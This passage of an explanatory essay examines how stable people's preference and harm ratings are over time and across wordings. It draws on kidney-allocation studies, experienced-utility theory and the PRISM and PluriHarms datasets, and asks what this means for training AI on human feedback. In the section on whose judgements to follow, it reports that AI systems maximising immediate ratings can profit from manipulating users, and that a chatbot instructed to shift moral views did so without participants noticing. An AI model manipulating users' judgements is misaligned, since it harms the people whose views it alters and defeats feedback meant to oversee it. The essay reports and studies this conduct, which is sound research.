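Pooling such ratings would hide the disagreement. Suppose 70% of users prefer the short answer at the time and only 40% prefer it a few days later. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the short answer's score is 0.85 higher than the long one's in the immediate ratings and 0.41 lower in the later ones. If the developer combines equal numbers of each, the short answer's score is 0.20 higher, which describes neither judgement. The developer would do better to fit separate scores and record which judgement each one measures. The developer could then give short answers to people who are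 cooking and fuller ones to people who say they want to learn, or ask users which judgement they want the assistant to follow.

The wording of a question can by itself change the standard people use to answer it. Stone and colleagues cite a study in which people reported how often they had been angry. They counted minor irritations when asked about the past week, but thought only of rare, intense anger when asked about the past year. Someone could therefore answer the two questions differently even with a perfect memory and no new information.

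Developers could estimate how much each reason for a changed rating contributes by varying the second request at random. Comparing users who see the original answer again with those who don't would show the effect of forgetting. Giving some users a verified correction as well would show the effect of new information. Another group would rate the answer both times on a named criterion, such as how quickly they could use it. If their ratings stayed the same while other users' ratings changed, the other users had probably changed the standard they were judging by.

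### Whether the moment or the later view should decide

Even with perfect information, people can disagree about which judgement should count. Kahneman and colleagues make the case for the lived moment. They define the total utility of an episode as the sum of its moments:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is how good or bad the person feels at time t and v converts the reports to a suitable scale, with neutral moments at zero. They derive this from three assumptions. Adding neutral time to an episode leaves its value unchanged. Making a moment better never makes the whole worse. And replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. It follows that extra pain can't improve an episode, so the people who chose the longer cold-water trial chose the worse one.

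Kahneman and colleagues can also point out that nearly everyone agrees that duration matters once their attention is drawn to it. When people see written descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one. This suggests that the memory-based choice was a mistake by people's own standards.

Critics focus on the assumption that each part of an episode has a value independent of the rest. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues that this assumption and the equal treatment of early and late moments raise philosophical problems and may need revision. For example, a cold, exhausting climb seems to have a different value if the climber reaches the summit than if they give up a hundred metres below it. Many people would also prefer a holiday that starts badly and ends well to one that does the reverse, even though adding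 up the moments gives both the same value if the moments are equally good.

Kahneman and colleagues reply that such effects belong in the reports of each moment. A climber who enjoys the summit more because of the struggle will report more pleasure there, but she can't report halfway up how the climb will end. *Back to Kahneman* raises a related doubt, arguing that momentary measures must capture everything relevant about the moment and that an episode must be independent of others it might be combined with. Episodes that meet both conditions may be hard to find.

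On the opposing view, the person's considered judgement should take priority. People remember a trip for far longer than it lasted, and they plan their lives partly by that memory. They can also weigh things that a rating of current feelings leaves out, such as whether the trip repaired a friendship. The holiday study partly supports this view, because the students' memories predicted what they wanted to do next. But it doesn't show that they were right to want it, because people act on their memories, so even an inaccurate memory could predict their choices very well.

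A memory isn't yet a considered judgement, either. People who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial picked the memory they disliked less, without weighing the trial's extra pain against its gentler ending. To make a considered judgement, they would need to know how long each trial lasted and how much it hurt before deciding. Records made during the trials help because they preserve details that people forget. The two sides therefore need not conflict as much as it first appears, since someone could treat her considered view as final and still want an accurate record of her moments before forming it. They do conflict when she has seen the record and still prefers the longer trial, because anyone who holds that only lived moments matter must say she is mistaken, while anyone who defers to her considered view must accept her choice.

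This difference matters a lot in practice for training. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in training one ChatGPT update. These ratings record a reaction at the time, while reflective interviews are meant to draw out a considered view.

### Neither kind of report is automatically about values

Most of the studies in this dispute measured pleasure, pain or satisfaction. But people often pursue what they value even when it is unpleasant both to experience and to remember. The woman who sat up with her father in hospital might rate the night 1 out of 10 for enjoyment, both at three in the morning and a year later. She would still do it again, because his welfare matters to her. Training an AI system only on her enjoyment ratings would teach it to favour going home.

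Kahneman and colleagues say their theory applies only where a separate value judgement has established that experience is the right criterion. Experience is a plausible criterion for a medical procedure that gives the same diagnosis however it feels to the patient, but much less so for caring for a parent.

The students' wish to repeat a trip and the BITE ratings are preferences or judgements about particular things, though either may reflect a value. A student who wants to return to Florida may value pleasure or loyalty to the friends who are going, or may just like warm weather. Someone who trusts an answer less after checking it has learned something about the answer. Her lower rating shows at most that accuracy matters to her.

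Asking how important a goal was, as the Polish researchers did, comes closer to measuring a value, but the timing still affects the answer. During the night at the hospital, the daughter may report that staying awake was all that mattered. Months later, by Robinson and Clore's account, she will probably answer from beliefs about herself. That makes her reports of emotion less accurate, but it may be an advantage when measuring values, because a belief about what she generally puts first is close to what researchers mean by a value trait. This would also fit Finnigan and Vazire's finding that a general questionnaire matched acquaintances' descriptions of personality better than averaged momentary reports did. But the belief could equally come from a stereotype of what a good daughter should care about, and she might report it just as quickly and consistently.

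## The same kidney decisions repeated over two weeks

Choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney usually reveals more about a person's values than rating a holiday does. The choice is still a preference, but it requires people to weigh things that matter to them, such as extra years of life and the needs of a patient's children. If these choices reflect lasting values, people should mostly choose the same way when they see the same two patients again.

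Test-retest consistency is how far a person gives the same answer to the same question on different occasions. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants three times, about a week apart, to judge dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants switched sides on whether the sacrifice was right. Two later studies used choices between kidney patients, which are closer to the comparisons that AI developers collect.

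### Ten sessions of sixty choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with members of the public. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they read about 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs came up in every session, once per session in the first experiment and twice in the second. The researchers varied which patient appeared on the left and the order of the facts to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

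The first experiment described patients by four facts, including their criminal record and how much they used to drink. The second used five, including years on the waiting list and weight. The researchers analysed only participants who had answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first experiment and 52 of 82 in the second.

| Repeated pairs | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average share of a person's answers that matched their usual one |
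|---|---|---|
| Six easy pairs, both experiments | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Three harder pairs, first experiment | 92%, 92%, 59% | 95%, 94%, 90% |
| Three harder pairs, second experiment | 63%, 53%, 72% | 86%, 86%, 88% |

People rarely changed their answers on the easy pairs. On the four pairs that divided participants most, they went against their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time on average. (The paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%, but the results for individual pairs don't reach 18%.) In the second experiment, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

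Careless clicking is an unlikely explanation for the changed answers. In the second experiment, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 for the most evenly divided pair.

The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the switching either. One easy pair differed on all five facts, just as the hard pairs did, and people still answered it consistently. How close the decision was for each person mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact and used these weights to score both patients. On the hard pairs, people with a smaller gap between the two scores changed their answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability.

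So a person can have stable values and still have unstable preferences. The long-term questionnaire studies suggest that she may care about children and about extra years of life for decades, yet she may waver between two patients when those concerns almost balance. She may even firmly believe that the patients' claims are equal, but the experiment gave her no way to say so. A developer who trained on one of her answers would then teach the system a priority she doesn't hold. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients would care who got the kidney.

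Developers can't simply leave out the close cases. Nearly everyone answers the easy pairs the same way, so the close ones contain most of the information about how a particular person makes trade-offs between patients.

### What a stability of 85% means

Both kidney studies define response stability for a repeated pair as

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times they saw the pair.

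A participant's usual answer is the patient they chose more often. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the paper on the larger study, describes this measure as the share of answers that differ from the usual one, but its formula gives the share that match it.

Suppose someone picks patient A 85% of the time. Her response stability is 0.85, and 15% of her answers deviate from her usual one. If each answer is independent of the others, the chance that two of them disagree is higher:

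2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%.

A researcher who asked her only twice would therefore have about a one in four chance of seeing her answer change. That would not mean a quarter of her answers were unrepresentative.

The scale also makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who chose by coin toss would average about 0.66 over six answers and 0.62 over ten, because whichever patient they chose more often would count as their usual choice. Guessing therefore produces a measured instability of 34% to 38% rather than 50%.

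When the deviations are random, asking again helps identify a person's usual choice. The majority of three answers from the woman in the example would match her usual choice 94% of the time, and the majority of five, 97%. But response stability does not depend on the order of the answers. A person who picks A all through the first week and B all through the second scores 0.5, the same as someone who alternates. A majority would be useless for the person who switched once, because their usual answer changed between the two weeks.

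Showing a pair twice in one session can help distinguish noise from change. If people contradict themselves within 20 minutes as often as they do across a week, the switching is probably noise. If they are consistent within each session but differ between sessions, something has changed, though it could be a passing mood.

### Four hundred people and eight facts

*Moral Change or Noise?*, published in March 2026, repeated the exercise with many more people. The researchers offered five sessions, up to three days apart. Each session again had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Eight facts described each patient. In one repeated pair, patient A is obese, has no dependent children, did not drink and has no convictions for violent crime. Patient B is of normal weight, has three children, had one drink a day and has two such convictions. The other four facts are the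 same for both.

Of the 1,410 people who enrolled, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Of these, 318 completed at least four sessions and 132 completed all five. Participants earned $12 an hour, and a session took about 22 minutes.

Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the repeated pairs. It was lowest when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and much higher when the facts were evenly balanced. The highest average, 20%, is more than half of what coin-tossing would produce. Instability may be higher among people who left early or failed the attention checks, since those who stayed and passed were probably more careful than most.

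People were less stable on pairs that were difficult by their own estimated weights, when they used more facts in their decisions, and when they took longer to answer. Boerstler and colleagues take these links as evidence that instability is more than random noise. That is reasonable for response time, but noise could account for part of the other two links. If a person answers erratically, her answers show no strong pattern, and a statistical model may give small weights to all eight facts. She then appears to use many facts and to find every pair difficult. The researchers reduced this problem for difficulty by putting everyone's weights on a common scale before comparing them.

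The cases were imaginary in both studies, and most participants had no professional experience of such decisions. A transplant doctor who follows a protocol might be more consistent, while someone deciding about a real patient might agonise longer and waver more. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how stable judgements are among people who actually allocate kidneys.

### Changes in a person's rule

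A person can change how she decides without changing her answer to any of the six repeated pairs. To detect this, the researchers in the larger study fitted a simple statistical rule to each person's 60 answers in a session. They then had the rules from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated model stability:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

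If two rules agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. It would be 1 if they always agreed and 0 if they agreed no more often than chance.

Part of any shortfall in agreement between sessions comes from the fitting, because 60 answers are too few to recover a rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this error by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. The rules fitted to different sessions of a simulated participant agreed on 88% of pairs. For real participants the figure was about 80%, so more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions may be fitting error.

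The same problem affects one of the researchers' more surprising results, that people seemed to resemble their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers. Rules fitted to different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, but the researchers fitted those rules to all of each person's sessions, so they contained less error than the rules fitted to single sessions. With equal amounts of data, that difference would probably have been larger.

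In the larger study, model stability was lower between sessions that were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Even people who finished all five sessions took only about eight days on average, which is too short to show whether their rules would keep drifting over months.

The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule | People | Use of facts over the sessions |
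|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more facts, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Relied on many facts throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Relied on the most facts throughout and changed their weights the most |

The researchers measured how evenly each person used the eight facts by calculating the entropy of the weights, which is zero if a person relies on one fact and about 2.08 if she weighs all eight equally. In both groups with stable answers, entropy fell modestly over the sessions (its correlations with session number were −0.23 and −0.19) as people relied more on the fact that mattered most to them. Dropout may explain some of this decline. If people with simple rules were more likely to finish all five sessions, average entropy would fall even if nobody's rule became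 simpler.

The groups are less distinct than they look in the table. A median split always labels half the sample unstable, however consistent everyone is. The measure of changing weights is also a running total, so it can only rise from session to session. It rose fastest in the least stable group, but erratic answers would make it rise faster even if those people's priorities never changed.

### What happened to models trained on the answers

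The researchers trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Some learned from one person's answers alone. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. They tested all the models on answers left out of training.

Individual models made more mistakes for people in the least stable group than for people in the most stable group. For individual Bradley–Terry models, the difference in error rates was 16 percentage points. For the pooled model it was only 5 points, but that model made more mistakes than the individual ones in every group.

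A model can have a higher error rate for some people because their answers vary more, even if it has learned their usual answers. If a person deviates from her usual answers 15% of the time, a model that always predicts those answers will be wrong on 15% of her choices. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers selected the least stable group for being hard to predict from one session to the next.

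Errors that grow with time are better evidence of change, because steady noise would affect early and late predictions equally. When the researchers trained individual models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors in the least stable group rose significantly for three of the four training sessions. For models trained on the first session, the fitted trend implies a rise of about 4 percentage points over the next 240 questions, compared with about 2 points in the most stable group. Some people's rules therefore seem to have changed, but over about a week this added much less error than their general inconsistency did.

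### Tired of the task, or settled on a view

Suppose the woman who cares for her father takes part. In her first session, she weighs the years of life each patient would gain, how many children they have and any violent crimes they have committed. By the fourth, she always chooses the patient who would gain the most years. She may be ignoring the other facts because she is tired of the task. Or she may have decided, after 180 comparisons, that a kidney should go wherever it adds the most life.

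Both explanations have support. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a common view among researchers that people construct their preferences when they are new to a subject. Few participants would have had a policy on kidneys before the study, so it would be natural for them to settle on one during it. Fatigue is also plausible because the task was long and repetitive. *How Much Credence Does It Take?* cites research on choice surveys that found no fatigue, and some learning, over many questions. But that study asked each person for 22 choices, while the participants analysed in the larger kidney study each made at least 180.

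Researchers who run choice surveys often use consistency to tell these explanations apart. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* compares the first half of a series of choices with the second, assuming that fatigue makes later choices less consistent and learning makes them more so. This test fails here because a shortcut is easy to apply consistently. Whether the woman is tired or convinced, always choosing the patient with the most years to gain produces stable answers and a simple fitted rule. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm which rule she is following, not why she follows it.

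In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point. They treat behaviour as the product of a person's wants and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including any biases. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. Even an observer who could predict every choice the woman makes could therefore explain her choices in several ways. She might want only to maximise years of life and choose well. She might care about three things but look at only one when tired. She might even want to minimise years of life and always choose the worst option by that standard.

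Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about how people reason or what they want that the behaviour itself can't supply. With such assumptions, behaviour can still be evidence. For example, if we assume that tiredness wears off overnight, a rule that is simple at the end of each session and complex again at the start of the next suggests fatigue. Boredom with the whole study might not wear off overnight, so we could miss it if we looked only for this pattern.

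Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with stable answers tended to rate more facts as influential than their choices seemed to reflect. We would expect this if they still cared about facts they had stopped using, so it slightly favours the fatigue explanation. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words. Participants may also have rated some facts as influential because they thought a responsible person should consider them.

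Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about the reasons for their choices, including those for two of the pairs that had produced unstable answers in the experiments by Boerstler and colleagues. Many ignored some of the facts for a reason. One offered a moral reason for treating having one child and having two as equivalent: losing a parent is a terrible loss for any child. Another also used fewer facts, but without offering a moral reason, falling back on years of life because they couldn't decide between a pair.

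Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their reasoning. One of them began to treat working hours as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six were unsure of some judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their choice. Interviews can therefore reveal reasons that choices alone don't show, but they can also change people's views, and the reason someone gives afterwards may not be what caused the choice. Eye-tracking, which *Lost in the crowd?* used in a choice survey, does not rely on explanations. It could show that the woman no longer looks at the number of children, but not whether she stopped because she was tired or because she had decided the number shouldn't matter.

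A third possibility is that choosing created the preference. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, participants rated holiday destinations before and after making hypothetical choices between them. The choices changed their ratings, and the change was still there two and a half to three years later. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* reports that other constructed preferences fade within minutes. *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that choices change preferences most when those preferences are weak or uncertain, as most people's views on kidney allocation probably are. If the woman happened to favour years of life in a few early choices, she may have come to believe in that rule because she had followed it.

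### Which of a person's judgements an AI system should follow

*Moral Change or Noise?* asks whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question for AI systems that can influence the person. In its example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. The paper compares eight ways to decide which judgements should count and finds a problem with each.

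| Judgements the system follows | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Her judgement of each event at the time | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Her final judgement of everything | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay |
| Her initial judgement | She can't change her mind |
| The judgements she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her develop better ones |
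| Her judgements at the time, with any influence on them forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her judgement of the next step only | Some harmful influence works in one step, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged set of judgements | Someone must decide which set is right |
| All the judgements she could come to hold, acting only if each rates the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

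A second example, about conspiracy theories, shows how the first row goes wrong. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates his first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, so he rates each later one at +100. His total is positive by the third exposure, so a system that maximizes the total will convert him even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

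No AI system was trying to persuade the kidney participants, so the reason they changed their answers is what matters. If the woman stopped considering children because she was tired, a developer should use her earlier answers. If she now has a reason for thinking that children shouldn't affect the choice, her later answers represent her better. If she switched between two patients because their claims seemed equal to her, neither answer represents her better, and the system should treat the pair as a tie. For people who still weigh many facts and contradict themselves, *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests either asking them about more cases until their views settle or pointing out the contradictions to them.

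*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) shows why it is unsafe to ignore people's reasons and trust whichever judgement lasts. In this experiment, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a neutral one. Their judgements moved in the intended direction after the persuasive conversations and did not change after the neutral ones. The effect was larger two weeks later, so a test of persistence alone would count the shifted judgements as settled views. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

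Even when nothing suspicious caused a change in someone's preferences, it can be unclear which preferences to serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that well-informed people sometimes come to want different things, and that no further facts will show whether to serve their earlier or later preferences. A developer could give weight to a person's past, present and future preferences, but would have to justify the weights. This approach also treats the person as a series of separate selves, when she may see herself as one person who can make commitments and revise them. Alice's first request was such a commitment, so an assistant that averaged it with her later craving would misunderstand what she had asked for.

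## Repeated ratings in two chatbot feedback datasets

The kidney studies could measure consistency because the researchers planned the repeats. People who collect ratings of chatbots seldom ask the same person the same thing twice, so their data rarely show whether that person would give the same rating again. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unplanned repeats in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They found many conflicting ratings, but some of their figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

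### PRISM and PluriHarms

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants first completed a survey, then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four different models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two answers to each further message. Participants took 70 minutes on average to complete the whole task, and together they rated 68,371 answers.

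For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of requests instead of answers. They asked 100 American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to respond helpfully to each of 150 requests. A language model had written eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers chose mostly from the middle of that range, where they expected people to disagree. Each person rated every request once, typically in about an hour.

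Because both tasks were short, neither dataset can show whether a rating lasts for weeks. Both also recorded participants' general priorities, but these predicted their ratings poorly. PRISM participants said in the survey how much they cared about qualities such as accuracy and creativity. After each conversation, they said how much those qualities had influenced their choice. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. PluriHarms participants completed a short version of Schwartz's value survey and questionnaires about morality and empathy. Their answers, together with age, education and other background facts, explained about 2% of the variance in harm ratings. Li and colleagues point out that personal traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation came from differences between the requests.

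### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues base their argument on two older findings. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, drew on interviews with the same Americans about politics in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many people's later answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. Converse's explanation was that many of them had no real view, which is where the idea of non-attitudes comes from.

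*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) draws on experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. For example, people may choose one gamble over another but offer more money for the one they rejected. Slovic took such results as evidence that people construct preferences. Constructed preferences differ from guesses because the way a researcher asks the question helps predict the answer.

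Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories and propose a different treatment for each.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but has to answer | Drop the answer or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever comes to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
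| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstands the task or reads carelessly | Fix the task or check the rater |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Use the answer in training |

They propose to tell these apart by testing consistency. Repeating a question later should expose non-attitudes. Rewording it without changing its meaning should expose constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two answers should identify people who favour whichever comes first. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at repeated ratings in PRISM and at differences in wording in PluriHarms, but did not run the order test.

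### How many pairs conflicted

Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of ratings by the same person on similar material as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. To find similar material, they used software that converts each message into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Overall share | Median person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
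| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages can't describe the same pairs. In an earlier draft, Ghafouri and colleagues reported that only about 27% of the people with similar pairs had any inconsistent ones, so the median person's share of inconsistent pairs among the 683 must be zero.

The 56.4% is close to the rate in a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs are inconsistent. Most of these pairs are probably different models' answers to the same opening message. The dataset's totals show that participants rated about 3.75 answers to each opening message, which would produce between 42,000 and 44,000 such pairs. If so, a gap of 15 points usually means that someone liked one answer better than another, which is what Kirk and colleagues asked them to judge. The rate doesn't show that a typical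 participant contradicted themselves half the time.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller pool, only 65 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so people may have had good reason to give different scores.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, and it comes from only seven pairs of requests. The language model's versions of a request differed in harm by design, and Li and colleagues allowed up to two versions of the same original request into the final set. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In 106 cases, a participant agreed with them and rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. Those reasonable distinctions make up 44% of the 240 cases counted as "inconsistent".

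A stricter count is more useful. On the three item pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, 7.9% differed by more than 15 points in the unexpected direction. Together, these are 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings, or 11.6%.

### Wording or noise

The largest conflict concerned two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One participant rated one version 100 and the other 0, and 24% of participants gave ratings more than 30 points apart. The group's average was 15 points higher for one version, so the wording probably influenced people. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence of constructed preferences. People may instead have inferred different purposes, since one version sounded more like a question about getting the most power from a reactor.

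Two questions about finding flaws in software produced a different pattern. Although 22% of participants gave ratings more than 30 points apart, the average ratings were almost equal, at 48 and 49. The differences look more like noise, or like personal reactions that cancelled out. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the data can't show how much ratings would have changed without rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people about reworded requests, too few to settle the question.

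People were much more consistent about two harmless questions on the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Only 5% gave ratings more than 30 points apart, even though the questions were about different facts.

### Identical answers with different scores

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM pairs with the same message, answer and model. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs into their four categories.

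| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

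It is hard to imagine a considered reason to rate the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. But a reader could reasonably see the neutral answer about Kanye West as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the conflicts, not of all ratings. Three ratings of one greeting make three pairs, so a single participant may account for three of the 25.

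The researchers acknowledge that the categories also depend on their own judgement. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they had used the type of content to assign the categories. Someone who rates a greeting may also have a real preference about warmth or brevity but apply it carelessly. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, so the sample provides very little evidence about the subjects that matter most here.

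It is also unclear how much time passed between the ratings. Several of the messages, such as a thank-you for some advice, read like replies in the middle of a conversation. A participant is unlikely to have typed the same reply in two conversations and received exactly the same answer. More probably, the model produced the same text twice and the participant saw both copies side by side. They might then have rated the copies differently because they thought they had to pick a winner. The difference would reflect a fault in the task rather than a change of mind over time. It would also do little harm in training, because a reward model gives identical texts the same score and so can't learn from a choice between them.

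This can't fully explain the greeting's three ratings. PRISM never showed more than two answers from one model at once, so the ratings must come from at least two separate turns. The participant couldn't see the earlier score and may have compared the greeting with different answers each time.

### Less consistent raters saw less harm

Averaging many ratings works well if people's errors cancel out, but in PluriHarms they may not. Participants who were less consistent by Ghafouri and colleagues' measure also judged the requests less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. An average of everyone is so between 6 and 7 points lower than an average of the more consistent half, and recruiting more people of both kinds would not close the gap.

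The difference can change decisions about what a chatbot should refuse. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix lists 17 reversals when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters and 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 requests is 11.3%, so the 18.6% may combine the 28 reversals from both tests. PluriHarms contains unusually many borderline requests, so even dropping half the raters at random would probably reverse some verdicts.

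A more serious difficulty is the measure of consistency itself, which doesn't use repeated or reworded requests. The researchers grouped requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio near zero means the person rates everything in a theme alike. But requests in the same theme may deserve very different ratings. For example, asking how background checks for gun buyers work is harmless, but asking how to evade them is not. Someone who rates these two requests differently will have a higher ratio than someone who condemns both.

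An invented example shows how this could produce the correlation without anyone contradicting themselves.

| | Five requests about weapons | Five other requests | Average | Ratio for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 60, 80 | 64 | 0.05 |
| Lenient rater | 0, 10, 40, 70, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | 25 | 1.4 |

Assuming that each list runs from least to most harmful, neither rater gives a more harmful request a lower score than a less harmful one. The strict rater has a low ratio mainly because the scale stops at 100. The lenient rater looks inconsistent because they draw finer distinctions among the weapons requests.

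The real correlation may have other causes too, and Ghafouri and colleagues are right that developers shouldn't assume errors cancel out. But nothing in the data shows that the stricter ratings are more accurate. Researchers would need to have people rate the same requests twice to find out whether unreliable raters really are more lenient. Screening raters by demographic or psychological traits wouldn't help developers find the inconsistent ones, because those traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

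### Whether better noise models would be enough

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the reply that statisticians already have tools for unreliable answers. For example, a developer can extend the Bradley–Terry formula by giving each rater a reliability b:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (r(A) − r(B)))).

When b is zero, the person chooses at random, so the reward model learns nothing from the choice. As b rises, smaller differences in quality are enough to nearly determine the choice. The developer could also let b vary by topic, so that a person's random choices about greetings don't reduce the weight given to their choices about politics.

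Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four categories need different remedies. Giving an answer less weight makes sense if the person has no view, but it doesn't fix a confusing question. They add that ordinary noise models poorly handle errors that lean in one direction, as they believe errors in the harm ratings do. This second point is weaker because a model can include a term for each person's leniency. Leniency also matters less when people compare two chatbot responses, because it affects both.

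A stronger reason to doubt that better noise models are enough is that they need suitable data. When each person answers each question only once, a firm minority view looks much like guessing, so developers who want better models have the same reason as Ghafouri and colleagues to collect repeated answers.

There is evidence that individuals rate requests in distinctive ways that a model can learn. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict their ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it received the group's average ratings instead. If the ratings were mostly guesses, a person's own examples would not have helped. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person rates everything highly, which is a habit in using the scale and doesn't necessarily reflect a value.

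### Consistent misreadings and sincere doubt

A person's ratings can be consistent and still not measure what the developer intended. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Each may repeat their own ratings a month later, and both sets of ratings express real preferences. But a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would treat their different readings of the word as a disagreement about which answer is better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests can't detect this. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the question, or checking whether particular questions work differently across groups.

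Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Even "necessary" seems too strong, since people in the kidney studies often changed their answers when two patients' claims were nearly balanced. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that a rater who repeats only about half of their two-way choices probably has non-attitudes, but a rater who sincerely finds the options equally good would produce the same result.

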